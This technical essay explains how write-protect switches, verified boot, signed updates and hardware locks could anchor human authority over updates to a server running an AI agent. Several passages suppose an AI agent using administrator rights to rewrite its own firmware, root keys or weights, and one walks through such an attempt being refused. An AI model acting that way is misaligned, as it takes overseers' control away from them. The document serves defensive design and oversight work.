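# Hardware write-protect switches as a physical root of authority over AI system updates

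## What an AI system update changes, and what a write-protect switch does

A write-protect switch is a physical control that permits or blocks changes to stored data. Computer makers have fitted such controls since the 1950s, at first to protect magnetic tapes from careless operators and later to protect firmware, the low-level code a machine runs first when it starts. On a machine that runs an AI system, the switch affects who has final authority over changes. If a program approves changes, another program may be able to change the approving program, so that program needs protection too. A switch that no software can move avoids this regress by leaving the final decision to the person who operates it by hand.

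The question matters more when the software can act, as an AI agent does. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other programs. People maintain servers by the same means. On the DGX B200, a server that NVIDIA sells for AI work, an administrator can update firmware with a command-line tool. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* also describes updating it over the network by using curl, a common utility for web requests, to send a request to the machine's management controller. The main start-up firmware needs a power cycle before the new version takes effect, and the administrator can trigger that with a command too. Nobody has to be at the machine, and any program with an administrator's credentials can issue the same commands.

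### What can change in a deployed system

Firmware is the lowest of the changeable parts. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in nonvolatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. NIST's statement that much device firmware is permanent or rarely updated does not describe AI servers well. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists component versions in 25 rows, a few of them for alternative makes of the same part. The rows cover the main start-up firmware, the management controller, the power supplies, the network cards, the drives and the graphics processors that run the model.

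The keys that verify updates can change as well. A machine accepts a signed update only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature from a key the machine trusts, and that key is stored as data like any other. Many computers use Secure Boot, an industry standard for checking start-up software, and Microsoft (2025) describes its hierarchy of keys. The platform key is at the top and usually belongs to the hardware maker. Anyone who holds one of the key enrollment keys below it can change the list of signatures the machine accepts and the list of those it rejects.

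Such keys change during ordinary maintenance. Two of Microsoft's three Secure Boot certificates from 2011 expired in June 2026 and the third expires on 19 October 2026, so Microsoft has been replacing them, automatically on most Windows devices. The DGX B200 release described above added Microsoft's newer enrollment key, signed with NVIDIA's platform key.

The operating system runs above the firmware and its keys, and controls which programs may read and write which files. The next parts are specific to AI systems. The weights are the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. An instruction file contains directions, in ordinary language, for how the agent should do its work. A permission file lists the tools the agent may use, and the program around the model enforces it. A memory store holds the agent's notes for later use.

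Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both text-based parts. The user writes the instruction files and the agent writes its own notes. Anthropic describes both as context, "not enforced configuration". The model reads and usually follows them, but nothing forces it to.

These parts change behaviour in different ways. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) divides a persistent agent into five changeable layers: the original training, the later training that shapes its defaults and refusals, its written self-description, its memory, and any changes to the weights while it is in use. According to Tallam, editing the self-description changes the instruction, whereas editing the weights changes what interprets it. A reviewer can read an edited text line by line, but can see the effects of edited weights only by observing the agent's behaviour.

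A small experiment by Tallam suggests that memory should be listed separately. Tallam rewrote an agent's self-description to favour quick, decisive answers, let the agent accumulate memories under the new text, and then restored the old text. A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the new style. The score was 2.0 for the original agent, 7.0 after the edit and new memories, and 5.4 after Tallam restored the text, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The test used only five tasks and one model family, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result shows that restoring one file may not restore the agent.

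All of these parts are persistent state, meaning data that survives a restart, unlike working memory. When an AI server starts, it copies the weights from disk into its processors' memory and computes from the copy. The agent's current conversation is also temporary. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session begins with a fresh context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Claude Code then loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the agent's notes. When an agent adds a line to those notes, it saves information from working memory to persistent state, where it can affect later sessions.

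Write protection protects only persistent storage. It ensures that the same stored version of a program loads at the next restart, but an intruder can still alter the running copy in working memory.

### From tape rings to flash chips

The simplest case of write protection is the plastic ring used with IBM's tape reels in the 1950s. Each reel had a circular groove around its centre, and an operator had to press a ring into the groove before recording on the tape. Operators learned the rule as "no ring, no write". Recording automatically erased whatever was already on the tape, and IBM wrote in its manual for the 709 computer that the ring's purpose was to prevent accidental erasure.

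According to a patent text on uspto.report, the ring on a mounted reel pressed a button on the tape unit, and current could reach the write and erase circuits only while the button was down. Without the ring, no write command from a program could change the tape. If an operator forgot the ring, the machine could only read the tape, which was the safer way to fail.

Floppy disks also had write protection, but the two formats Raymond Chen compares in Microsoft's *Just for fun* (2026) used opposite conventions. A 3½-inch disk had a hole with a small sliding door, and opening the door made the disk read-only. A 5¼-inch disk had a notch that made it writable, and the owner protected it by covering the notch with a sticker. If the sticker fell off, the disk became writable again. Anyone with a piece of tape or a hole punch could defeat these devices. They still prevented accidental writes and stopped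 some viruses, and they let whoever held the disk decide whether it could be changed.

The sliding tab on an SD card looks just like these but works differently. The card reader senses the tab's position, and the data is protected only if the reader then blocks writes. Switches on computers differ in the same way. A hardware-enforced switch is wired so that the storage chip blocks writes regardless of what commands software sends. With a firmware-read switch, software reads the position and then determines whether to allow the write. A third mechanism, the latch, is a lock that software can close but only a reset can open. A user may have no way to tell from the outside which kind a machine has.

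Early makers fixed start-up code in read-only memory at the factory, so it needed no write-protect switch, but correcting a mistake meant replacing the chip. Flash memory, which came into commercial use in the late 1980s, keeps its contents without power, and a machine can erase and rewrite it in place. This made firmware easier to repair, but it also allowed software to change the firmware beneath it. Write protection prevents such changes to a chosen part of the chip, the read-only region, while leaving a person some way to allow them again.

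The region is worth protecting because the rest of the start-up depends on it. In verified boot, each stage checks the next before running it. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* contrasts this with measured boot, in which each stage records a digest (a short fingerprint) of the next for later inspection and runs it regardless. Verified boot needs a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes is correct and from which all other checks start. NIST's glossary entry for *roots of trust* includes the definition "A starting point that is implicitly trusted."

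The UEFI Forum (2016), the industry group behind the Secure Boot standard, considers designs most secure when an unchangeable section of hardware validates the first signature, though it accepts that other approaches can work. The group's *Chain of Trust Introduction* (2019) states that rules protecting firmware from improper modification are not enough to prevent a compromised start-up, and that the machine must also validate every section of code that loads before the operating system.

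### One server as an example

Suppose a single server runs an AI agent. Its main board has a 16 MiB flash chip (about 16.8 million bytes) that holds the firmware and the key used to verify updates. This size is realistic, since NVIDIA lists a start-up firmware package of about 17 MB for one of its network switches. The server's disk holds the operating system, the model's weights, an instruction file, a permission file and a memory store. The model has 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, so its weights take up 140 GB, more than 8,000 times the chip's capacity.

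A write-protect switch on this server acts on the flash chip. When the switch is in its protected position, the firmware and the key stay as they are. Everything on the disk remains writable unless something else prevents it.

### The authority chain

Each layer of the server's software enforces the rule about who may change the layer above it. The operating system's file permissions control who may change the agent's memory store, and the firmware uses the key on the flash chip to check the operating system at start-up. This sequence of layers is an authority chain.

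The idea borrows its shape from work on start-up security. Arbaugh, Farber and Smith (1996), in *A Secure and Reliable Bootstrap Architecture*, divided the start-up of a personal computer into levels, from a small piece of trusted code at level 0 up to the operating system at level 4 and user programs at level 5. They wrote the ideal chain of checks as a recurrence:

$$I_0 = \text{True}, \qquad I_{i+1} = I_i \land V_i(L_{i+1}) \quad \text{for } 0 \le i \le 4$$

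Here $I_i$ is true if level $i$ is intact, $L_{i+1}$ is the next level up, and $V_i$ is the check that level $i$ performs on $L_{i+1}$. A level counts as intact only if the level below is intact and the check succeeds, so if one level is not intact, no level above it counts as intact.

The first line of the recurrence, that level 0 is sound, is an assumption. Arbaugh and colleagues state that it depends on the attacker being unable or unwilling to replace the motherboard or the start-up chip. *Patterns in the Secure Boot Chain* describes a later form of the same structure, in which hardware verifies the lowest layer of firmware, each layer verifies the one above it, and every layer is updatable. Each layer contains a checking function and the policy data it applies, so changing the data alone can change what the layer accepts.

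A check at start-up establishes integrity, which is whether code is what someone approved, while authority concerns who can change the code, the key or the check. The chain of authority needs a starting point too. If the example server's flash chip has no protection, the firmware checks the operating system, but the operating system can rewrite the firmware. The chain is then circular, and a program that gains control of the operating system can replace the firmware, the key and the check together.

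Adding another layer of software underneath only moves the problem to that layer. A machine has a finite number of layers, and if an instruction can change the lowest one, whatever can issue that instruction controls every layer above it. The problem is solved only if no instruction can alter the lowest layer.

A write-protect switch is one such ending, as are code fixed in read-only memory at the factory and a key that the maker burns permanently into a processor. The argument gives no reason to prefer one over the others. If the bottom layer needs correcting, somebody must replace factory-fixed memory, whereas a person at the machine can turn off a switch's write protection to allow a new version and then turn it back on. The argument also does not show that the protected firmware is sound, and a switch preserves faulty firmware just as reliably. It matters which version is preserved partly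 because of rollback, the installation of an older, validly signed version with known flaws.

There are three positions on using a write-protect switch on the example server. The first is that a hardware-enforced switch leaves the final decision on changing the firmware and the key to a person, even if an intruder or the agent itself controls all the software. The second is that requiring a signature from a trusted key can control changes well enough without a switch, and can allow urgent repairs without a visit to the machine. The third is that the switch protects the wrong thing, because the agent's behavior depends mostly on the weights, instructions, permissions and memories on the disk.

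## The case for a physical last word

The argument for a hardware-enforced switch starts from the assumption that every software defence has failed. In that case, an intruder's program has administrator rights, controls the operating system and can send any command to any device in the machine. It can disable any software that would block it, but no command can move the switch.

During an online argument about Secure Boot, NRArnot (2011), a reader of the Linux news site LWN.net, proposed such a control for ordinary PCs. In *For crying out loud*, NRArnot asked for something that an owner with access to the hardware can do but malicious software never can, and compared it to the safety catch on a firearm. The one exception was a robot, which might be able to reach its own switch, so its makers would have to put the switch out of its reach, in the equivalent of the small of a person's back.

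The argument holds only if an electrical signal makes the storage chip block writes and no program can change that signal. Google tried to meet both conditions in Chrome OS, the operating system of its Chromebook laptops. According to Chromium's *Write Protection*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome OS, the protection would hold even if the system were full of bugs that gave an attacker direct write access to all the hardware. The flash chip itself would stop any attempt by code on the main processor to change the read-only firmware.

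### How the pin protects the chip

A flash chip contains a small control circuit as well as storage. The circuit keeps its settings in status registers, single bytes that software reads and writes by sending the chip commands. The block-protect bits in these registers define a range of addresses, and the chip ignores any command to erase or write inside that range. These bits offer little security alone, since a program that can send commands to the chip can clear the bits and then write.

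The write-protect pin closes that gap. It is one of the chip's metal contacts, and it is active when its voltage is low, for instance when a wire connects it to ground. A further bit, which Chromium calls the status register write disable bit or SRWD, determines whether the pin has any effect. When SRWD is 1 and the pin is low, the chip no longer accepts the command that writes to the status register. SRWD and the block-protect bits are then read-only:

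$$\text{locked} = (\text{SRWD} = 1) \land (\text{pin low})$$

$$\text{a write to address } a \text{ succeeds only if } a \notin R$$

Here $R$ is the protected range, and software can change $R$ only while the settings are not locked.

The pin therefore protects the data indirectly, by locking the settings that protect it. Releasing the pin leaves the protection in place, but a program can then turn that protection off with a single command, according to *Firmware updates vs SPI write-protection*, part of the manual for flashrom, an open-source tool that reads and writes flash chips.

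As a result, while hardware protection is on, software can switch software protection on but not off. Chromium's *Firmware Write Protection* describes the same rule for the smaller processors in a Chromebook, such as the embedded controller that runs the keyboard and battery. Google uses this rule to let some devices leave the factory with the pin already low, SRWD still at 0, and temporary development keys on the chip. Software later installs the production keys and sets SRWD to 1, after which no command can undo the change.

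An owner cannot confirm the protection by looking at the switch. If SRWD is 0, a grounded pin protects nothing. Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection* describes how a developer can release the pin, clear the protection settings and restore the pin, leaving the read-only region writable. The reliable test is to try to disable the protection. flashrom's *Example of partial write-protection* recommends running the disable command with the pin in its protected position and making sure that it fails.

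### The switch and the screw

Some Chromebooks had a switch inside the case that controlled the write-protect pin. Others had a screw that touched a pad on the circuit board and connected the pin to ground. To unprotect the firmware, the owner shut the laptop down, opened it, flipped the switch or removed the screw, restarted in developer mode and ran a command to clear the settings. Google wanted this to take time and effort so that someone with only a few moments alone with the machine could not do it. In newer models a security chip drives the write-protect line, so it is harder to claim that software has no control over it.

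Despite the importance of the read-only firmware, Google left a way to change it. The Chromium project explains that whoever buys the device owns it fully and should be free to replace all of its software, including the firmware. Google's own engineers also need to correct firmware while they develop new hardware.

The designers did not try to stop somebody who opens the case. Chromium's *Firmware Boot and Recovery* places such attacks outside its scope, and Chromium's *Verified Boot* rates the machine as completely exposed to an attacker who opens it and rewrites the protected firmware. The security claim covers only attackers who act through software, the ones who can attack many machines at once without visiting any of them.

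### One refused write

So far the switch on the example server has covered the whole flash chip, but Chrome OS protects only part of it. Chromebooks use coreboot, an open-source replacement for the usual PC start-up firmware. According to coreboot's *vboot*, the protected part is typically a quarter of the chip on machines with Intel-style processors. On the server's 16 MiB chip, that is the upper 4 MiB, from address 0xC00000 to 0xFFFFFF. This read-only region holds the first code to run and the root key, the public key from which all later checks start. The other 12 MiB hold firmware that updates can replace. SRWD is 1, and the switch connects the pin to ground.

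Suppose malware, or the AI agent itself, has administrator rights and tries to put its own root key on the chip.

1. The program sends a command to clear the block-protect bits. Because SRWD is 1 and the pin is low, the chip ignores it.
2. The program reads the status register and finds the old value.
3. It sends a command to erase the block that contains the key. Flash memory needs this step because a write can only turn ones into zeros, so the chip must first set every byte in the block to 0xFF. The address lies in the protected range, and the chip leaves the block alone.
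4. The program reads the block and finds the original key.
5. It restarts the server in the hope of resetting the chip. SRWD and the block-protect bits are nonvolatile on this chip and the pin is still at ground, so nothing has changed.

A flashrom user who posts as zlatistiv published a log of nearly the same sequence on a real chip, an 8 MiB Winbond part connected to a Raspberry Pi. The user protected only the last 4 KiB. During setup, the first status register went from 0x44 to 0xC4, a single-bit change that lets the pin lock the settings. After the user connected the pin to ground, flashrom could neither disable the protection nor shrink the protected range to zero. When it tried to erase the protected block, 4,076 of the 4,096 bytes still differed from the erased value, and a second reading showed that the contents had not changed. A write to the rest of the chip succeeded.

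The log covers one chip, so other models could behave differently, but it matches what manufacturers specify. Microchip's *Hardware Write Protection* states that on its chip the pin and two status bits together prevent writes to the status register.

### How the protected code checks the rest

The program on the example server can still overwrite the other 12 MiB, so at the next start the read-only code checks the updatable firmware before running it.

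The check uses a pair of keys. Google keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in the read-only region, where an attacker can read it but not replace it. To approve a block of firmware $B$, Google computes its hash $H(B)$, a short value that changes if any part of $B$ changes, and transforms the hash with the private key to produce a signature $S$. The read-only code then tests whether

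$$H(B) = \text{RSA}_{\text{public}}(S)$$

where RSA is the signature method. Without the private key, an attacker cannot produce an $S$ that passes for altered firmware.

Chromium's *Firmware Verified Boot Crypto Specification* adds an intermediate key. The root key signs a signing key, and the signing key signs the firmware. If an attacker steals the signing key, Google can issue a new one in an ordinary update, while the private root key stays in secure storage. The plan was for a root key of 8,192 bits and signing keys of 1,024 bits, which are weaker but faster to check and easy to replace.

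To prevent rollback, each signing key has a version number $K$, and each firmware release has a version number $F$. The machine keeps the highest accepted values, $K^{*}$ and $F^{*}$, in a separate security chip, in an area that only the read-only firmware can write. It accepts an update only if

$$K > K^{*} \quad \text{or} \quad (K = K^{*} \text{ and } F \ge F^{*})$$

The updatable firmware exists in two copies. If the first fails a check, the read-only code tries the second. If both fail, it runs recovery code from the read-only region, and that code can load a signed image from a USB stick or memory card. An intruder who wipes all 12 MiB on the example server can therefore put it out of service, but cannot take over its next boot or make it permanently unusable. Somebody would have to bring the image to the machine to recover it.

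According to coreboot, the scheme depends on several assumptions. The compiler must have added nothing to the read-only code, and the processor must start as its maker documents. The flash chip must deliver only the code programmed into it, and it must respond to the write-protect pin. A switch supports the last assumption only if the chip works as its data sheet specifies.

### Ordinary updates and changes of ownership

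The coreboot developers say that most firmware updates do not need the write-protect switch. They distinguish updates that change what the firmware does from updates that change who controls the machine. This is their answer to the common objection that firmware needs frequent repair and nobody wants to open a machine each time.

An ordinary update might fix a bug or add support for a new device. On a Chromebook, the operating system writes it to one of the two updatable copies, and the read-only code checks its signature at the next startup. Nobody touches the switch, and the same party can still approve updates afterwards. An ownership update replaces the root key or the code that checks signatures against it, which determines who can approve every later update.

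If one lock covers both repairs and changes of ownership, making it easy to open also makes the machine easy to take over, and making it hard to open delays repairs. If ownership has its own lock, that lock can be awkward to open because people will seldom need to. Removing a case, moving a jumper, rewriting the chip and then reversing each step is too much work for monthly fixes, but reasonable for a change of root key.

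The disadvantage is that nobody can correct the read-only code without physical work. The flashrom manual warns that even updates to the rest of the chip can fail, because old protected code may be unable to find or start a newer version of the next stage. The owner may have to connect another device to the chip to repair it. Chromium's designers tried to limit the risk by keeping the recovery code as simple as possible and leaving most of the repair to the replaceable image on the USB stick. They also planned to change root keys only in new models, about once every four years.

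The split narrows what the person at the switch decides. On IBM's tape units, the operator used a ring to allow or prevent every recording. On a Chromebook, the person decides whose signature the device accepts, and that signer then approves individual updates remotely. The person has the last word because they can replace the root key, and no holder of a signing key can stop them.

### Rutkowska's stateless laptop and Purism's switches

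Chrome OS uses write protection to preserve code that its makers trust, but the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska wanted it because she did not trust the firmware. *State considered harmful* (Rutkowska, 2015) proposed a laptop with no persistent storage of its own. A laptop's main flash chip, embedded controller, wireless card and disk can all retain data, so malware in any of them may survive reinstalling the operating system. The malware can also use that storage to save stolen secrets, such as the key to an encrypted disk, for somebody who seizes the laptop later.

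Her design moves the firmware to a small external device, the trusted stick. The wires that normally run to the flash chip run instead to a port, through which the stick supplies the firmware. The stick presents the firmware and system software as read-only, and encrypts the user's files in a writable area. Rutkowska suggested that the user control updates with a physical switch on the stick that software cannot operate. The Register's *Trustworthy x86 laptops?* (2015) reported her explanation that if malware found a way to rewrite the start-up firmware, it still "would not be able to succeed".

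The stick also lets a user read its firmware on another computer, which a write-protect switch alone does not allow. On an ordinary laptop, the user has to rely on the machine to report what firmware it contains, and that report is only as reliable as the firmware that produces it.

Rutkowska saw limits to read-only storage. She was unsure whether Intel's Management Engine, a small computer inside Intel's processors that runs its own software, would start if it could not write to its firmware. Even with read-only storage, malware that got into the Management Engine could send secrets over the network while the laptop was running. She also advised against separate graphics processors, because they usually have their own flash memory and can often access the main memory directly. A server for AI work cannot do without them, because they run the model.

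Purism, a company that sells privacy-focused computers, put a simpler version into a laptop. Its *Librem 14 Features BIOS and EC Write Protection* (2020) announced a switch on the main board that write-protects the start-up firmware and the embedded controller. Owners could flip it to prevent anyone from tampering with the start-up firmware remotely. An attacker with the laptop in hand would have to remove the bottom of the case, and Purism suggested putting glitter nail polish on the screws to reveal whether anyone had done so.

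The switches did not protect anything at first. In *New Post*, a thread on Purism's forum, a user quoted the company's statement that it had fitted the physical switches but still had software and configuration work to do before they would trigger write protection. A reply explained that the protected addresses still had to be defined. In another thread, *EC protection, Librem 14*, an owner was advised to leave the switches off until Purism supported them. The delay follows from how flash chips work. A switch can ground the pin, but the chip has nothing to lock until software has set a range and turned on SRWD.

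### Who can reverse a switch, latch, fuse or mask ROM

A switch, a latch, a one-time fuse and a mask ROM (memory whose contents are set during manufacture) differ mainly in who can undo the protection, and therefore in who can correct a mistake.

| Mechanism | What applies the protection | Who or what can reverse it | How to correct faulty contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-protect switch | A person at the machine, once software has set the range | A person at the machine | Open the switch, rewrite the chip, close the switch |
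| Latch | Software, after each reset | A reset | The first code to run can install a correction before it closes the latch |
| One-time fuse | An electrical pulse, usually at the factory | Nobody | Use a spare fuse if the maker provided one, or replace the part |
| Mask ROM | The chip factory, in the chip's physical pattern | Nobody | Replace the chip |

A latch is weaker than a switch because software can usually reopen it by causing a reset, even though no program can reopen it directly. Its security therefore depends on the code that runs immediately after a reset, which has to lock the latch before any less trusted program starts, and anyone who can change that code controls the latch.

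*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) uses a latch in a system for repairing small internet-connected devices that are impractical to visit. After a reset, early startup code can download and install approved software before it closes the latch. A physical switch on the same device would prevent a compromised network service from changing the protected code, but it would also prevent an honest administrator from changing it remotely. The choice between a latch and a switch depends on whether the owner worries more about an unauthorised remote change or about being unable to make an authorised one.

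Fuses and mask ROM remove that choice, since neither the owner nor an intruder can restore the earlier state. A fuse is a tiny link in a chip that a pulse of current changes permanently. Makers can store a key in fuses after manufacturing the chip, but they must set the contents of a mask ROM beforehand. Rutkowska raised the possibility that software could blow some of the fuses in an Intel processor. That would let an intruder make a permanent change, though she thought it would be of little use for reinfecting the machine.

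Chromium's designers considered a true ROM for the first start-up code but chose flash with a write-protect pin. Flash let the factory write the code late in production, let developers change it with a simple hardware modification, and let one chip hold both the read-only and the updatable firmware. The designers also argued that the security loss was small, because anyone who could open the case and release the pin could also replace a ROM with a programmable part. That argument applies to laptops with a separate ROM chip, and the designers accepted that start-up code in the same package as the processor is more secure.

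### From the protected key to the weights

The same method can extend the authority chain on the example server to the model. The switch protects the root key and the first code to run, and that code checks the updatable firmware. The firmware checks the kernel, the core of the operating system. In Chrome OS the kernel has its own signing key, so a new kernel does not require new firmware. The kernel can check the files on the disk, including the model's weights, against a signed list of hashes.

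Chromium's example for a small system divides a disk image of about 75 MB into 4 KB blocks and hashes each one, producing about 19,200 hashes. It then hashes these in groups and repeats the process until one hash represents the whole image. Changing any block changes the final hash, so only that hash needs protection.

The weights on the example server take up 140 GB, or about 34 million blocks of that size. At 32 bytes per hash, the complete list is about 1.1 GB, far too large for the flash chip. The server can keep the list on the disk beside the weights, and someone with an approved signing key can sign the final hash, which is still 32 bytes.

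Checking all of this takes time. If the server can read and hash data at an assumed 2 GB/s, a complete check takes

$$\frac{140\ \text{GB}}{2\ \text{GB/s}} = 70\ \text{s}$$

The answer depends heavily on the assumed hashing speed. In Chromium's early tests, a small laptop computed SHA-256, a common hash function that produces 32-byte hashes, at 26 MB/s. At that rate, the same check would take about 90 minutes. The designers rejected even a five-second delay at start-up and decided to check each block when a program first read it. This saves a laptop much of the work because it seldom needs every file. A model server gains less because it has to load all of its weights anyway, but it can hash them as it loads them. It should hash the copy it will run, because a program could change the file between a check and a second read.

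A valid result shows only that the weights were the approved ones when the server loaded them. If the server then runs for 30 days, an intruder who gains control on the second day can alter the weights in working memory, and the start-up check will not reveal the change during the remaining four weeks. Chromium's analysis describes a similar problem on laptops. If an attacker with full privileges replaces the browser on disk, verified boot detects the change at the next restart, and users remain exposed until then.

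A restart removes the altered copy from memory, but not the flaw that let the intruder in. According to Chromium, the same attack may succeed again if no update has fixed the flaw. The intruder may also have left something in data that the system must be able to modify, such as an agent's memory store, which no fixed list of hashes can cover. The switch provides a dependable way to return to approved firmware and weights, as long as somebody restarts the machine.

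The server's designer must also decide how much authority over the model to give the person at the switch. If a signing key approves the final hash, new weights are an ordinary update, and that person controls only which root key the server trusts. The designer could instead store the 32-byte hash in the read-only region. Nobody could then install a different model that passes the check without moving the switch, but each new model would require a visit to the server.

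The coreboot developers had firmware in mind, so their distinction does not settle which arrangement is better. A firmware fix normally does not change who controls the machine. New weights change how an AI agent behaves, and if the agent administers the server, they also change what uses the administrator's rights. New weights are therefore more like a change of ownership than a firmware fix is, even when the same company signs both.

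No AI developer appears to have documented a hand-operated write-protect switch for model updates. The hardware protections discussed for AI have other purposes. dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes security chips and protected processor areas that let a remote party verify what software an AI accelerator is running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers proposals to limit how many accelerators can work together and to report where they are. A thesis by Forzani (2026) presents a hardware switch that cuts off or slows a model's computation on a signal from an external monitor, but the switch does not control updates. Write-protect pins and signed firmware are established practice on laptops, but using them to protect a model's weights is still only a design.

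## The case for signed updates without a switch

A write-protect switch controls when someone can change the firmware, but not what they write. Suppose an engineer opens the switch on the example server to install a new root key. Until the engineer restores the protection, any program with administrator rights can write to the same addresses, and the flash chip cannot distinguish the engineer's key from an intruder's. The position of the switch shows that somebody was at the machine, but not who it was or which change they meant to allow.

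A digital signature ties an approval to the exact contents of one file. The signer can be in another country and sign weeks before the machine installs the file. One signature works for every machine that trusts the key, and anyone with the public key can check years later whether a given file was signed with the matching private key. A company can also require several people to sign.

Chrome OS protects its root key with a switch or screw and approves updates by checking signatures. The stronger claim is that a machine can do without the switch. The chain of authority must still end in something software cannot rewrite, but that can be a key in one-time fuses or checking code in mask ROM, so nobody has to touch the machine.

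### A signed update, step by step

Suppose the example server has no switch. Its maker has burned the root key into fuses, and the first code to run is in ROM. The server runs version 7 of its firmware and keeps two copies of it. A counter holds the lowest version the server will accept, which is also 7. The maker now releases version 8.

1. The maker writes the version number into the firmware file and computes the file's hash. The number has to be inside the signed file, or an intruder could relabel an old release as a new one.
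2. The maker uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature.
3. The file and the signature travel to the server over any network. The connection need not be secure, because the next step reveals tampering.
4. The server copies the file into memory that the operating system cannot reach, computes the hash again, and checks the signature against its fixed public key.
5. It compares the file's version number with the counter.
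6. It writes the file over one of the two firmware copies and leaves the other alone, so that a power failure halfway through does not leave it without working firmware.
7. It restarts from the new copy. If version 8 starts properly, the server raises the counter to 8. If not, it returns to version 7.

In step 7, the server raises the counter only after version 8 has started successfully. Raising it earlier would rule out version 7, so a faulty release could leave the server with nothing to run. Once the counter is at 8, the old copy is useless for recovery, so the server should replace it with a second copy of version 8.

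Forging the signature is impractical. The US standards institute's guidelines, discussed below, require a security strength of at least 112 bits, meaning the best known attack takes about $2^{112}$ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 160 million years. An attacker will get further by stealing the private key, persuading someone to sign a bad file, or finding a way around the check or the counter.

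### Protection, detection and recovery

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2017) is the most detailed public account of what a signature scheme needs to support it. The 2017 document is a draft, and NIST issued the final version in May 2018 as Special Publication 800-193. The draft covers the whole platform, meaning the hardware and firmware that a computer needs to start and operate. A platform may contain tens or hundreds of small controllers, including those in disks, network cards and graphics processors. The draft requires every device with changeable firmware to check its own updates or rely on another device to check them.

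The guidelines are organised around three principles. Protection keeps firmware and important settings from unauthorised change, detection finds changes that got through, and recovery restores a good version. *Firmware Resiliency*, an open specification from OpenPROT, builds on the same principles.

A signature check gives no protection if a program can write to the flash chip by another route. Regenscheid therefore requires non-bypassability, meaning that the signed route must be the only one, apart from a special procedure for someone physically at the machine. The write protection must either stay on permanently or, like a latch, come on before any less trusted code runs. Regenscheid also notes in the draft that hardware may give more assurance here than software or firmware. A signature scheme thus relies on write protection just as a switch does, but a valid signature lifts the protection,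 rather than a person operating the switch.

Detection means checking code before it runs, and the checker must remain trustworthy after an attack on the firmware it examines. Recovery can use a backup image in separate storage or a fresh copy from the network. After an attack on thousands of machines, automatic recovery is the fastest way to get them working again, but some administrators would rather start it by hand so they can preserve evidence first. Regenscheid also warns against restoring the version the attackers broke into, since they can break in again.

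A switch contributes directly only to protection. It can keep detection and recovery code intact, but somebody still has to write that code.

Regenscheid distinguishes between authentic and authorised updates. An update is authentic if it comes from the right source, usually the manufacturer, and nobody has altered it. It is authorised if someone with the right to decide, usually the owner, has agreed to install it. The manufacturer's signature shows only that the update is authentic. In a data centre, an administrator typically authorises updates remotely with a password or other credentials.

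On the example server, an AI agent with the administrator's credentials cannot install firmware of its own, because it lacks the private key needed to sign it. It can still decide which of the maker's acceptable releases to install, and when.

The draft guidelines also permit, but do not require, a secure local update, in which a person's physical presence at the machine replaces a signature. An administrator could use it to repair firmware that the normal process can no longer reach, or to return to an earlier version on a device that forbids rollback. Neither a command from a remote console nor any signal that malware could imitate counts as presence. Regenscheid suggests dedicated buttons or hardware jumpers as relatively direct ways to prove presence. The draft warns that local updates expose the device to rogue administrators and anyone else with physical access.

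### CASU: a lock that opens only for an approved update

*CASU* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to some of the simplest computers in use, microcontrollers of the kind found in sensors, which run at 1 to 16 MHz and have about 64 KB of addressable memory. Earlier protections for such devices mostly relied on remote attestation, in which a trusted server requests proof of the device's current software. This detects tampering only after it has happened, and it can miss malware that removes itself between requests.

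CASU prevents the change in the first place. A small hardware monitor runs beside the processor and watches two things: where the current instruction comes from, and which address the processor or another component is writing to. In simplified form, it enforces two rules:

$$\text{write to protected memory} \land PC \notin T \ \rightarrow\ \text{reset}$$

$$PC \notin E \land PC \notin T \ \rightarrow\ \text{reset}$$

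$PC$ is the address of the current instruction, $E$ is the region that holds the approved software, and $T$ is a region of ROM that holds the update code. The first rule allows only the update code to change the approved software. The second allows the processor to run only the approved software and the update code. The processor resets if an intruder exploits a bug to overwrite the approved software, or places new code in working memory and jumps to it.

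To install an update, the trusted server sends the new software with an authentication token. The code in ROM recomputes the token from the software it received. If the tokens match, the code installs the software, moves the boundaries of $E$ to fit, and produces a confirmation for the server. If no valid confirmation arrives, the server treats the update as failed.

The token relies on a secret key shared by the device and the server instead of a public-key signature, because De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found that even verifying such signatures was not viable on the chip they used. Anyone who reads the shared key can authorise updates, so it needs protection from reading as well as from overwriting, whereas a public key needs protection only from overwriting.

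CASU does nearly the same job as a write-protect switch without needing a person to operate it. When a physical switch is set to allow writes during maintenance, any program could write. The CASU lock opens only while one piece of ROM code is running, and that code installs only what the server has approved. Its design does not cover physical attacks, and nobody can correct a mistake in the ROM without replacing the chip. Its two rules also suit a device with one processor and one small program. A server for AI work has dozens of components with their own firmware, and its operating system has to load new programs constantly, so a single monitor of this kind could not simply do the same job there.

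### Signed permission to run an AI chip

Some proposals for governing AI use signatures to control whether a chip may run at all. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an early version called offline licensing, intended to make smuggled chips useless. A chip would stop working unless it had a valid licence, a small file signed by a regulator. Each licence would contain the identity of one chip, a serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor.

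When it starts, the chip checks the signature, its own identity, and that the serial number is higher than any it has used before. It records the number, counts down the allowance and halts at zero until it receives another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles. At an assumed 2 GHz, that is

$$\frac{10^{15}}{2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{per second}} = 500{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 5.8\ \text{days}$$

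In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware update might let existing chips support the scheme within a year. The chips would need firmware verification, rollback protection and a small amount of secure memory, and NVIDIA's public documents suggested that its H100 had all three.

The design also ranks the parties who hold keys, with the manufacturer above the regulator. The regulator's public key is stored in the chip's firmware, which the manufacturer signs. Anyone with the manufacturer's private key could therefore release a version that replaces or removes the regulator's key. The regulator's authority over the chip depends on the manufacturer continuing to sign firmware that enforces the licences.

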